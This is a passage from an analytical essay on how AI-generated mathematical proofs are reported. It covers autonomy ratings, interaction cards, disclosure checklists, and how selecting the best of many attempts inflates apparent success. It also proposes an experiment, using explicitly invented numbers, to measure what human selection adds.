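For the June benchmark, First Proof avoided the problem by running the systems itself. It also planned a less formal experiment for June and July, in which anyone could try any system on a separate, smaller set of problems. Abouzaid and colleagues asked participants for a complete transcript, with full details of human involvement, and a record of the resources used, such as the number or cost of tokens. The organisers would not formally verify that the systems had worked autonomously or that the solutions were correct.

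This request covers prompts, corrections and cost, but the user with 50 proofs might think the requested transcript of "the interaction" means only the one conversation that worked. Requesting transcripts of every conversation about the problem would prevent that misunderstanding.

Feng and colleagues propose rating each mathematical result on two scales, autonomy and mathematical significance. The autonomy scale has three levels: H for primarily human work, C for a collaboration in which both sides contribute something essential, and A for essentially autonomous work by AI. The significance scale runs from 0 for negligible novelty to 4 for a landmark breakthrough. They rate their best autonomous result, a paper about constants in geometry, as A2, which means that AI produced the core mathematics and the result is good enough to publish in a research journal.

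These levels don't account for output selection. Feng and colleagues rated their Erdős results level A on the grounds that people only corrected minor inaccuracies. But mathematicians had also picked those results out of 200 answers, most of them wrong. By the same reasoning, the user's published proof would be level A, although the system was wrong 49 times out of 50. The rating reasonably describes who wrote the mathematics, but not what the system can do alone.

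They also propose a "human-AI interaction card", a short table of who did what. One card describes a paper about networks. The mathematicians asked for a proof of an inequality, and Gemini 3 Deep Think supplied it. When they asked for a harder extension, Aletheia outlined a proof containing the crucial ideas, and the mathematicians worked out the details.

The card makes the division of labour clear, but it omits failures. According to a footnote elsewhere in the paper, the mathematicians gave the same prompt to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. A card should also include the number of attempts and what people discarded.

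Other scales define high autonomy differently. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), the highest level includes regular human review and course correction. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper about building an AI model, reserves its highest level for AI that also sets its own research objectives. Its contributors rated AI at level 4 out of 5 for running experiments, but only level 2 for designing the model's architecture. A claim that a system works "at the highest level of autonomy" is therefore of little use unless it names the scale and the task.

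*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a study of AI in information theory, recommends stating how someone found the solution and what checks they made, instead of giving the whole paper one label. In the cases it surveys, people formulated or selected the main research question.

The most thorough proposal is the checklist from Jiang and colleagues, including Tao. It covers the problems attempted, failed or excluded work, the total used to calculate any success rate, and people's decisions to select or correct outputs. It doesn't explicitly include the expertise of the people who made those decisions, which readers need to judge whether they could get the same result.

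The checklist also requires version numbers, because a count of results can go out of date. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from the October collection because they shared a sign error. A count of the collection's proofs made the day before would have included them.

Ordinary disclosure rules may cover much less. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) surveyed computer scientists about what authors should disclose. The details it listed included the model's name, the task and the human oversight, but not the number of attempts. An author could disclose all of these without mentioning 49 wrong proofs.

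### How do published claims compare?

The table applies the list to three results described above. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both worked on First Proof's ten February problems.

| | OpenAI, February | Aletheia, February | FrontierMath Erdős benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per problem | "A few" for some problems | Two | One |
| Who chose | OpenAI's researchers | Software within each run; expert grades between runs | Nobody; Lean checked the proofs |
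| Prompts and corrections | Described, with simulated examples | Original problem text; no changes to the answers | Fixed instructions; no human guidance |
| Harness | Unreleased model, with help from ChatGPT | Described in outline | Published |
| Cost | Not given | Given only relative to an earlier problem | Limit of $300 per problem |
| Failures | Final attempts published, but not discarded ones | Published for both runs | Reported for every problem |
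| Who picked the problems | First Proof | First Proof | Bloom, in advance |

OpenAI says its examples "aim to simulate our manual interactions" with the models. The examples show what kind of help people gave, but not how often.

Aletheia's result shows why the attempts matter. Google DeepMind reported six correct solutions out of ten, taking the better of two runs on each problem. The runs used different versions of the underlying model, and one solved four problems while the other solved five. Feng and colleagues published the grades for both runs, so readers can see that a single run would have produced four or five correct solutions, not six.

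When a claim leaves out a detail, readers should accept only the conclusions that would hold under the least favourable plausible assumption about it, even though the omission does not show that anyone is hiding something. For example, someone who doesn't know how many attempts a system made can conclude that it produced a correct proof, but not that it usually would.

The best check is to run the system again. Suppose a user reports one correct proof in 50 attempts, and someone else makes 200 attempts with the same model and prompt but gets none. If the true success rate were one in 50, 200 straight failures would happen less than 2 per cent of the time, so the user was probably lucky or left something out of her report.

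Publishing a proof makes the test harder to repeat, because a system with internet access can find the proof. Feng and colleagues call research problems "single use" for this reason. Anyone repeating the test should use the original version of the model without internet access, or try similar problems with no published solutions.

### An experiment to measure what choosing adds

A full record shows what people did, but not how much their choices improved the results. To measure that, researchers could take 100 problems with answers that software can mark and have a system make 50 attempts at each. They would give the same outputs to a random picker, the system itself, a novice and an expert. Each would choose one output per problem without seeing the marks or editing the outputs.

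Suppose the results were as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| Selector | Correct choices | Gain over the row above | What the result or gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random picker | 5% | – | The unaided success rate |
| The model itself | 15% | 10 points | How well the model recognises its own correct answers |
| Novice | 20% | 5 points | What an ordinary user adds |
| Expert | 70% | 50 points | What expertise adds |

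If the company sells the system with the model's own selection built in, the system's score is 15 per cent. The company could truthfully advertise 70 per cent, but a customer without an expert should expect about 20.

Software could also count how many of the 100 sets contain at least one correct answer. If 80 do, the expert missed a correct answer in ten of them.

If the novice instead scored 68 per cent, almost anyone could recognise the right answers, so expertise would explain very little of the gain. If the novice scored 2 per cent, worse than the random picker, the system's wrong answers would be more convincing to a novice than its right ones.

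The experiment used only 100 problems, so the five-point gap between the model and the novice could easily be due to chance, though the 50-point gap between the novice and the expert could not. The model's result depends on whether the model compares the answers or scores each one separately.

Experts may also solve the problems themselves and then look for an output that matches. To test for this, researchers could give the problems to similar experts without showing them any outputs. If those experts solved 60 per cent, the system's outputs would have added only about ten percentage points.

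In real work, experts repair outputs as well as choose them, so a separate group could be allowed to do both. If that group scored 85 per cent, 15 points more than the group that only chose, the difference would measure the value of repairs. The experiment would still not measure the effect of choosing partway through a proof.

At five minutes per output, each human selector would also need more than 400 hours to read all 5,000. Using ten attempts per problem would save time, but at a 5 per cent success rate only about 50 outputs across the 100 problems would be correct, so even a perfect selector could score no more than about 50 per cent.

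### Rewriting a vague claim

The user published her proof with a note that the system had proved the theorem. With some invented details to fill the gaps in the story, a complete version of her claim might read:

> Model X, in its March version with default settings and no internet access, produced one correct proof of this theorem in 50 attempts, a number fixed in advance. Each attempt was a separate conversation in an ordinary chat window, and the prompt contained only the statement of the theorem. Nobody corrected or edited the proofs. A mathematician with a doctorate in the field, who had been unable to prove the theorem herself, spent 30 hours finding the correct proof among the 50 attempts, and a colleague checked it independently. They found no earlier proof in the literature. The 50 attempts cost $40. The mathematician also tried two other theorems that she needed for the same paper,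 with 50 attempts at each, and got no correct proofs. All 150 transcripts are available online.
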